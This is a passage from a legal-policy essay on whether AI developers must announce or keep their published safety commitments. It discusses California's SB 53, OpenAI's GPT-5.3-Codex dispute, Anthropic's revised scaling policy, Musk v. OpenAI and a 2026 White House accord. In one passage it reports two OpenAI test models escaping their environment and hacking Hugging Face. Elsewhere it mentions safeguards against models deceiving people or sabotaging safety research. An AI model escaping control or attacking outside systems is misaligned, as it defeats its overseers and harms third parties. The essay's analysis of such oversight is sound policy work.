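A statute can also protect people whom securities law does not. Legislators can leave out Rule 10b-5's requirements about share dealing, reliance and loss, and let an official act solely because a developer did not publish the required notice. A statute also avoids Judge Easterbrook's main objection in *Gallagher*, that judges should not invent a disclosure system that the legislature had declined to adopt. Someone who accepts the narrow view of fraud can therefore consistently support a statutory duty to update.

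Supporters also argue that governments need the information. AI changes so fast that a rule made early may be a bad one, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California responded by letting developers design their own precautions, requiring them to disclose what they do, and giving public bodies the means to check, as Ziosi and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California agency that receives reports under the law, so they know the subject well but have a stake in it.

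### California's SB 53

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to do that many.

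The main duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must write a safety framework, publish it conspicuously on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased model weights and how it revises the framework. The law does not specify how strict these measures must be.

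The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also comply with the framework, so it cannot lawfully depart from a commitment without changing the text. Suppose the developer in the computing example had put its 15 percent pledge in its framework and cut the share on 10 September. To make the cut lawfully, it would have to change the text, then publish the change and its reasons by 10 October.

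This requirement is close to the duty to update that courts have been reluctant to recognise, but it has two weaknesses. First, DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, found no definition of "material modification" in the law. A developer must therefore make the first judgement about whether its own change is material, and it has an obvious interest in finding the change minor. Second, the month's delay suits a change that takes effect slowly but not a release of open weights, since nobody can recall the copies.

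The law does not require a marked-up comparison or a list of changes either. A developer has to justify "that modification", which is hard to do without mentioning it, but a reader who wants to check that no change was left out must find the old version and compare the two.

### False statements, redactions and penalties

SB 53 also prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It applies wherever a developer makes the statement, so a blog post or a job advertisement could violate it.

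There is an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", and a statement must meet both conditions. The recruiter who advertised the January pledge without knowing about the cut acted in good faith, but the company may not have acted reasonably in not telling her. Carelessness alone could therefore be enough for liability here, although it is not enough under Rule 10b-5.

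The exception depends on the circumstances in which the developer made the statement, so the argument from *Stransky* applies again. An announcement that was honest and reasonable in January probably remains lawful in December, no matter how misleading it has become. The ban on false statements is therefore largely a duty not to deceive, and the requirement to update comes from the 30-day rule.

A developer may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This is a reasonable compromise where a full notice would help thieves. But the developer does not have to send the full text to the state unprompted, so an official who suspects that a redaction hides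 something merely embarrassing will have to ask for it.

Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties under these provisions. A court can impose up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. For a developer that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The statute does not explain how to count violations, so a developer that misses a deadline by 60 days may have committed one or many. Bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent. Suits under consumer and unfair-competition law also remain possible because the Act leaves duties under other laws intact.

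SB 53 makes hidden changes somewhat easier to discover. It bars developers from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks for telling the Attorney General that they reasonably believe the company has broken the law. An employee today could report a broken commitment to the Attorney General, who can demand documents, instead of resigning and speaking out as Jan Leike did at OpenAI, if the law covers that commitment.

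### What the law leaves out

Many commitments fall outside SB 53's 30-day rule. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. A developer could drop a promise to protect children from a chatbot, or to label AI-generated images, and the rule would not require it to publish anything.

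The law also mostly leaves out pledges about openness and corporate control. The framework must describe the internal governance used to carry out its procedures, but it need not disclose who elects the directors or whether a charity controls the company. The table shows how the law would have applied to the changes described earlier if it had been in force at the time and the developer had been large enough to be covered.

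| Change | Would SB 53 have required the developer to publish something? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds the methods behind GPT-4 | No. Developers need not disclose their training methods |
| OpenAI reportedly withholds computing power from its superalignment team | No, unless the pledge was in its safety framework |
| OpenAI adds a footnote exempting some adapted models | Yes, if the change was material. OpenAI would have needed to justify it |
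| Meta becomes more cautious about open weights | No, unless its framework had promised to release them |
| xAI drops outside testing of its safeguards | Probably. The use of outside assessors is one of the ten topics |
| Google publishes the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card 22 days late | Probably. A safety report is due by the day of deployment |

The Gemini entry is uncertain because the law excludes models that a developer shares mainly for development or evaluation. Google called its release experimental and might have relied on that exclusion, though the exclusion would be hard to apply to a product open to the general public.

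An incident in July 2026 exposed a similar gap in the law's rules on reporting accidents. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The statute's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires actual death, injury or catastrophe. OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed. OpenAI itself revealed the hack, and in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

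Supporters of a general duty to update can fairly cite this episode. Legislators had tried to list the events that mattered, but a serious event that was not on the list occurred within seven months of the law taking effect. A judge applying a general standard could simply have asked whether the public needed to know.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. This was the first model OpenAI had released that it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, high cyber capability called for safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, the watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and so had broken both California's law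 and its own rules.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said the safety report issued with the model had clarified its intention to require the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber capability with an ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

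The clarification may have changed the framework even if it accurately stated what the developer had always meant. Suppose a school's published policy is that "overnight and foreign trips need two teachers". The school sends one teacher on an overnight trip to a nearby town, and tells parents that it had always meant trips that are both overnight and foreign. If the staff who wrote the policy did mean that, and had applied it that way before, the school has explained its rule. But if most parents had taken the policy to cover any overnight trip and any foreign trip, the school has also withdrawn a protection they were relying on.

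For a duty to update, the parents' reading should count for more, because the duty exists to keep the audience from holding false beliefs. A 2025 post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, gives a little evidence of how outsiders read the framework before anyone had a stake in the answer. It noted in passing that cyber capability was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. The remark helps the Midas Project's case but doesn't settle the matter, because it was about which categories counted, not whether a model also needed to be autonomous.

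A safety report for one model was also a poor place for OpenAI to clarify a general policy, because a ministry that consults the framework will not think to look there. If the clarification was a material modification, SB 53 gave OpenAI until 7 March to publish a revised framework with its reasons. If it was only an explanation, the law did not require a new version, but OpenAI should still have corrected a sentence it knew to be ambiguous. A sensible rule for regulators would be to treat a clarification as a change whenever it permits something that a reasonable reader of the old text would have thought forbidden.

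The good-faith exception would not necessarily have protected OpenAI, because it applies to misleading statements and the statute has no matching exception for failing to follow a framework. But a court would first have to decide what the framework meant, and a developer has a decent chance of winning that argument if the text is ambiguous. Developers could therefore benefit from drafting their frameworks vaguely.

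No official finding on the allegation appears to have followed. In late September, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a demand for information from OpenAI, but the formal investigation it describes concerns the Hugging Face incident. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said his office was still monitoring the wider industry's compliance. He told an audience that month that his office was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, as Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta*. Ten months after the Midas Project's complaint, outsiders still do not know whether the state regards the clarification as a lawful reading, an unlawful change or something not worth pursuing, and they will remain uncertain unless it announces a decision.

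### One document for the law and another for everything else

Anthropic now maintains two safety documents. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other legal requirements. It said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what it believes best practice should be, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

The documents overlap, but each covers something the other does not. Anthropic says the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological threats, and harmful manipulation. The voluntary policy has no capability thresholds for these, but it has one for the automation of AI research.

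When it published the compliance framework, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensures developers' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, the best-known commitment in the industry, from its voluntary policy. It announced the change and explained why. But if the law covers only the compliance framework, the 30-day rule did not require Anthropic to disclose the change, and only the company's own voluntary rule about publishing revisions did.

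OpenAI adopted the same arrangement on 28 May 2026. It designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its safety framework for the purposes of SB 53. Material updates go to board committees, and OpenAI commits to publishing a changelog with justifications within 30 days. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had kept its Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

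The new document is vaguer on the point disputed that February. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but the document has no rule that a high cyber rating triggers safeguards against misalignment. If the Midas Project made its complaint about a model released today, OpenAI could reply that the rule is in a voluntary document. This matters in practice because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Under OpenAI's designation, the 30-day rule would not apply to the rewrite.

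There is a reasonable argument for keeping the legal document separate from the safety plan. The legal document has to use the law's definitions, and lawyers will want the company to be able to prove that it followed every sentence. A safety team may want to publish an ambitious plan that it isn't sure it can carry out, and it might publish less of that plan if every line exposed the company to a penalty. OpenAI also says that its Preparedness Framework may use different definitions of catastrophic risk and doesn't depend on computing power thresholds.

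However, developers may not be entitled to decide which document counts. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary policies both seem to fit that description. OpenAI states that its two documents "together describe" its practices, and refers readers to the voluntary one for details of who makes decisions. The Attorney General could argue that the law covers both of a developer's documents. A developer could reply that it must publish "a" framework, and has done so. No court appears to have decided between these readings.

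Legislators could avoid the problem by separating the two duties that SB 53 combines. A developer would have to comply only with the document it files under the law, but would have to announce material changes to that document and to any other public policy it has on catastrophic risk. Anthropic could then keep an ambitious voluntary policy without facing a penalty each time it fell short, though it could not drop part of the policy without saying so.

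### New York, Europe and federal pre-emption

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and adhere to them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The revenue threshold is $500 million, the same as California's. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendments, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer that already announces changes to its framework as California requires should have little more to do in New York.

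New York and California also differ in who can fill gaps in their laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules as well as enforce them. The department may be able to define what makes a change material, or decide whether a clarification counts as a material change, without waiting for a lawsuit. California's SB 53 gives no state agency a comparable general power. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, which American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with New York's and California's.

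The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a provider signs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

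Signatories must give each revision of their framework a version number, a date and a changelog that describes how and why it changed. They must send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The code sets a shorter deadline and more exact requirements than SB 53, but it requires less disclosure to the public. Signatories have to publish only a summary of the framework, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a hospital manager may never hear about a change that a European official learns of within a week. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also serves as its summary for Europe.

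The code also has a rule about keeping safety findings current. OpenAI says it will reassess a model, and update its report as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. It will also consider an update every six months for its most capable models. The rule is triggered by a change in the facts rather than a revision of a document, so it resembles the duty that the Ninth Circuit was accused of creating in the Orexigen case. It is more workable here because it covers one kind of report, which goes to an expert office.

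The European Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the AI Act in August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

US federal law may yet displace the state rules. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", a phrase quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a ruling that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. By its own terms, SB 53 gives way to federal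 law where the two conflict. In November 2026 Ziosi and colleagues were still writing about how California should implement it.

Several developers say they would prefer one national rule to fifty state rules. Whether a national rule would preserve a duty to publish changes depends on its wording. Anthropic's five-point summary of the federal law it wants includes published frameworks, safety documents for each model and a ban on lying about compliance. It mentions updating a model's documents when the model changes substantially, but not announcing changes to the framework. If Congress enacted only those five points and overrode state law, the 30-day rule would no longer apply.

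### Undertakings and intentions in British takeovers

British takeover rules address how the public can tell a promise from a plan, which SB 53 does not. In 2009 the American food company Kraft began trying to buy Cadbury, the British chocolate maker. Cadbury had been planning to close its Somerdale factory, near Bristol, and move production to Poland. Kraft said it believed it could keep the factory open. In February 2010, a week after winning control, it announced that Somerdale would close after all, because the move to Poland was too far advanced.

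The Takeover Panel, which regulates bids for British companies, publicly criticised Kraft that May. It accepted that Kraft had sincerely believed what it said, but found that Kraft had no adequate basis for that belief because it did not know the details of Cadbury's plans. American law applies much the same idea to statements of opinion under *Omnicare*.

The Panel tightened its rules in 2011. It introduced the present system in January 2015, after Pfizer's failed bid for the drug company AstraZeneca raised similar doubts about whether a bidder's assurances could be relied on. Under the Takeover Code, a company that wants to say what it will do after a takeover now has two options.

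The company can give a binding post-offer undertaking. The undertaking must be specific, state how long it lasts and set out any conditions prominently. It must also be possible to judge objectively whether the company has complied. The company must consult the Panel before giving an undertaking and report on its progress afterwards. The Panel can appoint an independent supervisor and ask a court to enforce the undertaking. For example, when the Japanese company SoftBank bought the chip designer ARM in 2016, it undertook to keep ARM's headquarters in Cambridge and at least double its British workforce within five years.

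Alternatively, the company can make a post-offer intention statement. This must be accurate when made and rest on reasonable grounds, but the company may change its mind. If it does so within 12 months, or another period it specified, it must promptly announce what it is doing instead and explain why. Since 2018 it has also had to publish a statement at the end of the period confirming whether it carried out its stated intention.

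An AI developer could use the same two labels. "We will give safety research 15 percent for three years" would be an undertaking if the developer filed it as one. Otherwise it would be a statement of intention, which the developer could withdraw by announcing its decision. The researcher, the hospital and the ministry would know from the start which one they had been given. The compulsory report at the end is also attractive because it would show whether the developer had drifted away from the 15 percent without ever deciding to.

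The comparison is limited because a takeover bid is a single event that a regulator is already watching, and the bidder needs support from shareholders and politicians for a few months. Developers make commitments throughout the year to people with little bargaining power. A 12-month period would also be too short for the January pledge, although the Code allows companies to specify a longer period.

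Kraft's case also shows the limits of notice. Kraft announced its change of plan within a week and gave a reason, which would have satisfied almost any duty to update, but the workers at Somerdale still lost their jobs.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A developer could object that a statute requiring it to update its commitments would force it to publish statements it would rather not make, on a subject where experts disagree.

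Courts are more tolerant of disclosure requirements when the speech concerns a business's own products. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the services offered, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. A notice that a developer has reduced safety research from 15 percent of its computing power to 5 percent fits that description well, because it states a fact about the company, takes one sentence, and corrects an impression the company created.

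The objection is stronger when a law demands explanations. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in California, held that a state law's reporting requirements probably violated the First Amendment. The law made large social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation, which the court said obliged them to reveal their opinions on contested political questions. A developer could make the same argument against SB 53, which requires it to write about which AI risks might be catastrophic and to justify any material change to its approach.

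Defenders reply that the developer is describing its own engineering and management. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, and the developer can still say that it considers the whole subject exaggerated. It does not have to take a position on other people's opinions, as a social media company does when it explains what it counts as hate speech. Companies selling shares to the public have long had to describe their risks in far more detail.

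A narrower statute would be easier to defend. SB 53 compels large developers to publish a framework even if they would rather say nothing about safety. A law confined to voluntary commitments would apply only to developers that had chosen to make them. Legislators could also require just the old text, the new text and the date of the change, without the reasons. If a court struck down SB 53's requirement of a justification, the rest could survive, because the Act provides that its parts are severable. Developers would then still have to publish the new version within 30 days, but they would not have to explain why they had changed it.

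## The view that announcing a change is not enough

Supporters of a duty to perform object that a duty to update would let a developer drop a pledge to pause at any time, provided it said so. Such a pledge is easy to keep while the developer's safeguards are ahead of its models. It matters when the safeguards have fallen behind and a rival is about to release something better, which is also when the developer most wants to drop it. Similarly, a man might promise to stay sober at a party and drive a friend home, then text her that he has been drinking. He has not deceived her, and she may be able to find a taxi, but she wanted a promise that would hold even when he felt like a drink.

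Some supporters also worry that a duty to update would make abandoning a promise respectable, since a developer that published its notice on time could call itself fully compliant. Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that a mild rule can have this effect. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that lateness roughly doubled when six Israeli day-care centres began fining parents for collecting their children late. Parents apparently came to see the fine as the price of extra time. The comparison is loose, because a developer that announces a broken promise damages its reputation and cannot know beforehand by how much. Anthropic's reputation suffered to some extent in February 2026, when it announced that it was dropping its promise to pause.

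### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made one of the most detailed complaints. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, but argued that the company had broken promises that people had relied on, and that this would make it harder for developers and governments to trust one another.

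Much of his evidence concerns what Anthropic's staff had said about the policy. When a critic complained that an early version did not make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, alleged that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to regulate.

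Anthropic's defenders can cite the policy itself, which contained an escape clause as well as a right to amend it. Version 1.0 let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 went further and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, giving their own views in the GovAI analysis, conclude that the promise to pause was always conditional. They add that many people thought it was binding and that Anthropic "failed to correct that impression". Hubinger has said that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move.

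The escape clause does not cover everything version 3.0 allows. As Mowshowitz points out, the clause was meant for cases where a rival had already created the danger, or was about to, so Anthropic would add little to it. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to reach a dangerous level of capability first.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that in 2023 and 2024 the company and many of its staff had presented a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3.0 reflects, and that this showed poor judgement, including his own. But he rejected the idea that on some particular date the commitments had turned from firm to conditional. He said staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, and could read drafts close to the final text for at least three months before it came out.

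The public learned of the changes thirteen months after that January. If the duty to update begins when a company decides on a change, Anthropic was probably on time, because Mowshowitz reports that the board had approved the changes only "very recently". Under the *Time Warner* standard of "active and serious consideration", Anthropic may have been months late. A researcher who accepted a job there in December 2025 because of the promise to pause could not have read the drafts until she started work.

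### Whether the new policy is worse

A critic can think that Anthropic broke a promise and was right to do so. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said Anthropic should never have published it. He approved of dropping it but still wanted people to hold the company accountable. Mowshowitz wrote that essentially no one was asking Anthropic to keep its promises just because it had made them, even if the resulting pause made no sense. These critics want a developer to face consequences for breaking its word, which is compatible with allowing it to do so. They therefore support a duty to keep commitments less than their anger suggests.

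Williams and Freund consider three options Anthropic had. It could keep the promise and pause, at the risk of falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, but then it would have an incentive to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else, which they think was the best option. They also accept that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because that would have triggered very expensive safeguards.

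GovAI's analysts at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and some of their worries remain. They argue that a real pause would have been a believable signal of serious danger because it is costly. If a developer instead reports that the risk is unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model, it will not cause the same alarm. They also worry that other developers may copy the weaker promises without copying the new reports. But they note that Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place and promised a significant effort to match any rival's more effective ones at comparable cost.

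Staff at Anthropic went further in defending the new approach. Thomas thinks that fixing precise thresholds and safeguards years ahead was a bad way to set safety policy, although he felt "something like mourning" for the old approach. His colleague Sam Bowman said that Anthropic was working out which firm commitments had the most leverage, now that the political environment was less promising than it had expected. Habryka answered that a company can't find this out by making firm commitments and then changing them, because commitments it can change in this way aren't firm.

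Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argued that developers do not yet know enough to choose binding commitments wisely. He also complained that people had treated the old policy as hard commitments. Mowshowitz replied that public anger was the enforcement mechanism. If a developer cites that anger as a reason to stop making commitments, nothing is left to enforce them. But one reader of his post protested that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking its safety promises than they punished OpenAI for, in the reader's view, laughing at the idea of safety.

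Good evidence supports the charge that Anthropic misled people about how firm its promise was, and one of its employees largely accepts it. It is much harder to judge whether the new policy is worse, because Anthropic never had to choose between pausing and breaking the old policy.

### What could make a commitment binding

Public promises sometimes become contracts. In the 1890s the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. Louisa Carlill used it, caught influenza and won her case in the English Court of Appeal, because she had done what the company asked in return for its promise. Developers ask nothing of the people who read their safety frameworks, so there is usually no exchange and no contract. A hospital could insist on including the 15 percent pledge in its contract with the developer. Even then,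 the two could later agree to remove it, and a court would normally award the hospital its financial loss, which might be nothing, rather than order the developer to move its machines.

Promissory estoppel allows a court to enforce a promise made without anything in exchange if someone reasonably relied on it and breaking it would be unjust. In 1982, Dan Cohen, a political consultant, gave two Minnesota newspapers damaging information about a candidate after their reporters promised not to name him. The editors named him anyway, and he lost his job. In 1992, the state's Supreme Court upheld an award of $200,000 on this basis. A researcher who turned down another job because of the January pledge would have a similar complaint. But she would have to show a clear promise, and a developer that had reserved a right to amend the pledge would say she should not have relied on it. Someone who had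 never heard of the pledge would have no claim. The court could also limit the researcher's award to her lost pay, which would leave safety research's share at 5 percent.

Charitable trust law requires someone who accepts money for a stated charitable purpose to use it for that purpose, and it protects the purpose itself rather than the individuals who heard it stated. The main obstacle to applying this law to AI developers is that most are ordinary companies that raised money from investors. Where there is a charity, the state attorney general normally enforces its purposes, and members of the public can't. Founding documents also tend to be vague. In its 2015 certificate of incorporation, OpenAI said that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and a lawyer could cite "seek" and "when applicable" to defend a great deal of secrecy.

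A business can write a commitment into its charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders can sue over that balance, and they need at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The shareholders and directors can also amend the charter. The people who can enforce a commitment to go slowly may therefore be the ones who would profit from breaking it.

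Conditions agreed with attorneys general have so far gone furthest in requiring a developer to do more than announce changes. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business arm into a public benefit corporation after long negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit's safety committee can stop the release of a model. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance, so the agreement combines a duty to perform with a duty to update.

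The officials had this leverage because OpenAI was a charity that wanted to restructure. They could not have demanded the same of Anthropic or Meta. A later attorney general could agree to relax the conditions or fail to enforce them, and a user who thinks OpenAI has broken one can only complain to the officials. The conditions mostly concern who makes decisions, and they do not restore the superalignment pledge or the founders' promises about openness.

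### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce those founding promises in court. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He alleged that co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had won his support by assuring him that OpenAI would remain a non-profit, work for humanity's benefit rather than private gain, and share its technology openly unless safety required otherwise. OpenAI instead set up a for-profit arm in 2019, took billions of dollars from Microsoft and kept the methods behind GPT-4 secret.

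OpenAI denied making any such binding promise. It said that Musk had supported a for-profit structure in 2017, provided he controlled it, and that he was suing to hold back a competitor of his company, xAI.

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June and filed a federal one in August. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on, but in January 2026 she ruled that there was enough evidence for a trial. Some of that evidence came from private notes Brockman wrote in November 2017. He wrote that he could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they adopted a for-profit structure three months later, "it was a lie".

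Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial. He still claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust, that they had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them commit the breach. He asked for any award to go to OpenAI's non-profit rather than to him.

The trial began in Oakland at the end of April 2026. On 18 May the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims. Neither she nor the jury decided whether the founders' statements had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI owed anyone openness, or whether its for-profit structure had broken a promise. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

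The case is therefore weak evidence about whether founding promises can bind a developer. Musk was also an unusually strong plaintiff. He had given a large sum, had private emails with the people who made the promises, and could afford years of litigation. An ordinary user who believed OpenAI's announcement in 2015 would have had none of these advantages.

### Slow changes and time limits

Musk had three years to bring his main claim from when he knew or should have known of the breach. He filed in August 2024, so he needed to show that he did not have sufficient reason to sue before August 2021. By then OpenAI had created its for-profit arm, temporarily withheld GPT-2 and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. In September 2020 Musk had written publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He argued that he had doubts at the time but accepted reassurances, and became certain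 only when Microsoft prepared to invest far more.

If someone had sued OpenAI in 2019, a judge might well have found that it had not yet broken any promise. Its non-profit still controlled the business, and the company released the full version of GPT-2 that November. When an organisation changes gradually, there may be only a short period in which the breach is serious enough to prove and recent enough to sue over, and nobody can be sure at the time that it has begun.

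Suppose a developer that has pledged 15 percent of its computing power to safety research cuts the share by two percentage points every six months. The fifth cut, two years after the first, brings the share to 5 percent. If a three-year limit on suing runs from the first cut, it expires a year after the last one. A researcher who tolerated 13 percent and then 11, hoping that the share would recover, may have used up most of her time to sue. If the developer made the cuts secretly, courts would often start the limit later, but she would then have to argue about which rumours should have made her suspicious.

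A duty to update would settle part of that argument, because each notice would be dated and describe the change. But each notice would also start the time limit for legal claims over that change. A careful developer could truthfully announce a series of small cuts and let claims over the early ones expire before the total became shocking. Legislators who wanted a duty to perform could address this by treating connected cuts as a single breach and starting the time limit at the last one. They could also bar a developer from relying on a time limit for any change it had failed to announce.

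### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a new set of voluntary commitments. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX.

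The accord is one page long. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes or paraphrases most of it. Each company agrees to run controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and keep the models from hacking other systems. An internal team must check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator must also assess them. An independent committee of the company's board must receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

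Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). He said he would name someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no means of enforcement.

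The wording is in some ways firmer than that of earlier pledges. The companies that signed the White House commitments of 2023 intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues. The new signatories say they are committed to these steps "regardless of whether this is required of companies". In the reported text, they also do not make their promises depend on what rivals do, unlike Anthropic, which now does so for its most demanding safeguards.

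The accord is much weaker at defining compliance. The reported terms include no deadline for hiring an auditor, so a company without one in 2027 could say it is still looking. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Some may hardly need to change anything, since the six companies had already adopted several of the practices, as Deutscher (2026) noted in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*.

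Under the accord, the companies agreed to meet regularly and update its standards as models improve. But the reported terms contain no procedure for amending the four commitments or withdrawing from them, and no promise to tell the public about such changes. If Meta dismissed its outside auditor, those terms would not require it to say so. A duty to update would, but it would not require Meta to hire another auditor.

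Those who want developers to have a duty to keep their commitments, rather than just announce changes to them, would have to add an enforcer. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency rather than to the companies' leaders. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, answered that existing security laws would punish negligent companies. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start".

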